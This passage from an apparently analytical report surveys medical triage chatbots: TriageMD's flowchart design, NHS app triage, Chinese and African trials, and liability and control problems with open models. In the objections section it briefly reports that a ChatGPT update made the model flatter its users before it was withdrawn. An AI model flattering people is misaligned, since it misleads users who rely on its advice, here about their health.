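Another way to reduce dependence on a model is to let it make fewer decisions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built a chatbot called TriageMD around 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's *Family Medical Guide*. Doctors can read the charts, correct them and trace the path that led to any piece of advice. An LLM does three jobs around them:

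- **Choosing the chart.** The woman with the cough gives her age, sex and main complaint. The software ranks the charts by how closely their descriptions match her words, and the LLM picks one from the top ten.
- **Reading her replies.** The chart asks a yes-or-no question, perhaps whether she is breathless at rest. If she answers that she feels worn out, the LLM has to recognise that she hasn't answered, and ask again.
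- **Wording the conversation.** The LLM turns the chart's next question or final advice into ordinary language.

The system handled 99.10 per cent of 37,200 simulated replies correctly, but the researchers counted an error only when it moved on with a wrong reading, because asking again does no harm. When the simulated patient was vague, the system was both confident and right only 23 per cent of the time. It mostly asked again, which might lead real users to give up.

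Choosing the chart was harder. The system's first choice was right for 84.66 per cent of 2,000 simulated opening statements, and it sometimes confused related complaints such as chest pain and shortness of breath. If a chart has six questions and mistakes are independent, the chance of choosing the right chart and reading every answer correctly is 0.8466 × 0.991⁶, or about 80 per cent. The right chart was among the three closest matches 95 per cent of the time, so the researchers propose showing users those three. The patient would then have to choose, and the Oxford participants did badly at picking from a chatbot's suggestions.

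LLMs also wrote everything the simulated patients said, working from the chart descriptions, so every patient had a problem that one of the charts covered. The right chart was chosen 91 per cent of the time when GPT-4o played the patient and 80 per cent when Gemini did. In the Oxford experiment, simulated patients named a relevant condition far more often than people did. The TriageMD figures show that an LLM can follow a chart, but it would take a trial with sick people to find out whether they reach the right advice and act on it.

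A readable design can still rely on privately owned parts. The charts come from a private association's book, whose fourth edition dates from 2004, and the LLM was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. But because the medical rules are kept outside the model, a health service could switch to another LLM without rewriting them. It couldn't do that with a chatbot whose medical knowledge is spread through its weights.

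### Tools that governments and donors run

In England, NHS 111 online already takes its questions from NHS Pathways, a set of triage rules that the state owns and a group drawn from the medical royal colleges oversees. In July 2026 the NHS announced that its app would use AI to direct patients to a GP, a pharmacy or A&E, as part of a £10 billion technology programme. The tool should reach 200,000 people in its first year, but health leaders questioned the evidence behind it (Stan, 2026, *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*).

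Rifai (2026), in an Arabic version of a BBC report, adds that an early test at a group of GP practices in Sussex cut the number of people waiting on the phone by 29 per cent. Phone queues measure how busy the practice was, and a tool could shorten them either by sending people to the right place or by wrongly telling them to stay at home. The NHS plans to offer the tool to all the app's users by April 2028. In October, *NHS AI Triage Deployment Will Affect Millions* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reported that details of the tool's clinical validation, and of safeguards for groups who might lose out, were still unclear.

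Aldane (2026), in *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery*, presents the wider programme as a way to cut waiting times for millions of patients. That aim is reasonable, but it gives a public owner a financial interest too, because a health service short of appointments saves money when its software sends people to a pharmacy, much as an insurer does. If the advice was wrong, patients can at least complain to a public body that has to treat them.

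Public institutions in China have tested chatbots with patients in larger trials than most companies have published. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 2,069 people at two hospitals in western China, who were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with the chatbot and 4.4 without it, and patients who used it found it easier to communicate. Specialists rated its reports 3.7 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, against 1.7 for the usual reports, though these gave only the patient's age and sex. The researchers did not measure whether patients recovered.

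Patients, nurses and community health workers helped to design that chatbot. In an earlier simulation it did better than a version of the same model given extra training on local consultations, which may have taught that version the shortcuts of overworked doctors. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, asking residents of 11 provinces to help shape a chatbot for people outside hospital. In an early test in the mountains only four of ten people could finish a consultation, so the engineers added functions that worked offline.

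All 2,113 people in the trial that followed used the chatbot, and half of them first watched short videos on how to talk to it. Those who watched the videos showed more awareness of their health needs in the conversations (2.95 against 2.34 out of 5), though rural people gained less than city dwellers. Since everyone used the chatbot, the trial can't show whether it was better than no chatbot.

Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Their intended users had a say in how they worked, unlike ChatGPT's users, but an American company still controlled the model. In July 2024 OpenAI had begun blocking access to its developer service from mainland China.

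Elsewhere in Asia, India's government runs a free telemedicine service, eSanjeevani, in which software from Wadhwani AI, an Indian non-profit, suggests possible diagnoses to doctors. In Africa, the main programmes for clinics combine donors' money with technology from an American supplier. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues in Kenyan clinics used an OpenAI model and found no significant fall in treatment failures. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 African primary-care clinics and their communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Okumu warns that celebrating before the evidence is complete could waste the technology's potential.

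Rwanda already lost one digital health service when Babylon collapsed. If donors stop paying for a rented model after 2028, clinics will have to find the money or do without. A downloaded model would decline more slowly. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on the device. It searches a library of medical guidelines for the three most relevant passages, and a small version of Google's Gemma 4 uses them to answer. If the project's funding ended, the assistant would still work, but nobody would add new guidelines or fix its mistakes. Its developers have tested its answers on 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses, but this test did not measure health outcomes for mothers and babies.

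### Objections to open and public tools

Open models can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. If a hospital installs DeepSeek through a software contractor and the system suggests the wrong drug, the patient could blame the doctor, the hospital, the contractor or DeepSeek, which licenses the model without any warranty. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* examines this problem in Chinese hospitals, using the Civil Code, government guidance and past court cases. A hospital patient can at least sue the hospital, but someone who downloads a medical model to a phone and follows its advice may have nobody to sue. A clinic that adapts a model for diagnosis may also take on a device maker's legal duties without realising it.

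Open models weaken some safeguards. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model to drop its warnings, and the maker can't recall a faulty version. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI withdrew the update for everyone within days. With an open model, thousands of clinics would each have to hear about the fault and replace their copy. But researchers can find faults more easily in a model they can keep and test for as long as they like.

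Public bodies are also slow. OpenAI took about six months to move its health feature from a waiting list to general release in the United States, while the NHS allows almost two years to bring its triage tool to all app users. Many people with symptoms will use ChatGPT in the meantime. Some of that delay would be worthwhile if the NHS used it to test the tool with patients and publish the results.

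A country that gives up American proprietary models may come to rely on Chinese open ones. Four of the six general open models in NAVER's comparison of reasoning models came from Chinese companies. A hospital that runs one on its own computers sends no data to China, unlike a patient who uses DeepSeek's own app. But the hospital can't see the model's training data, and it has no claim on the next version if the company stops publishing its weights. Google's Gemma is an American alternative with the same limits. A health service that wanted to rely on neither country could build on Apertus, whose makers publish its training data, but Apertus currently scores 9 points below MedGemma on medical benchmarks.
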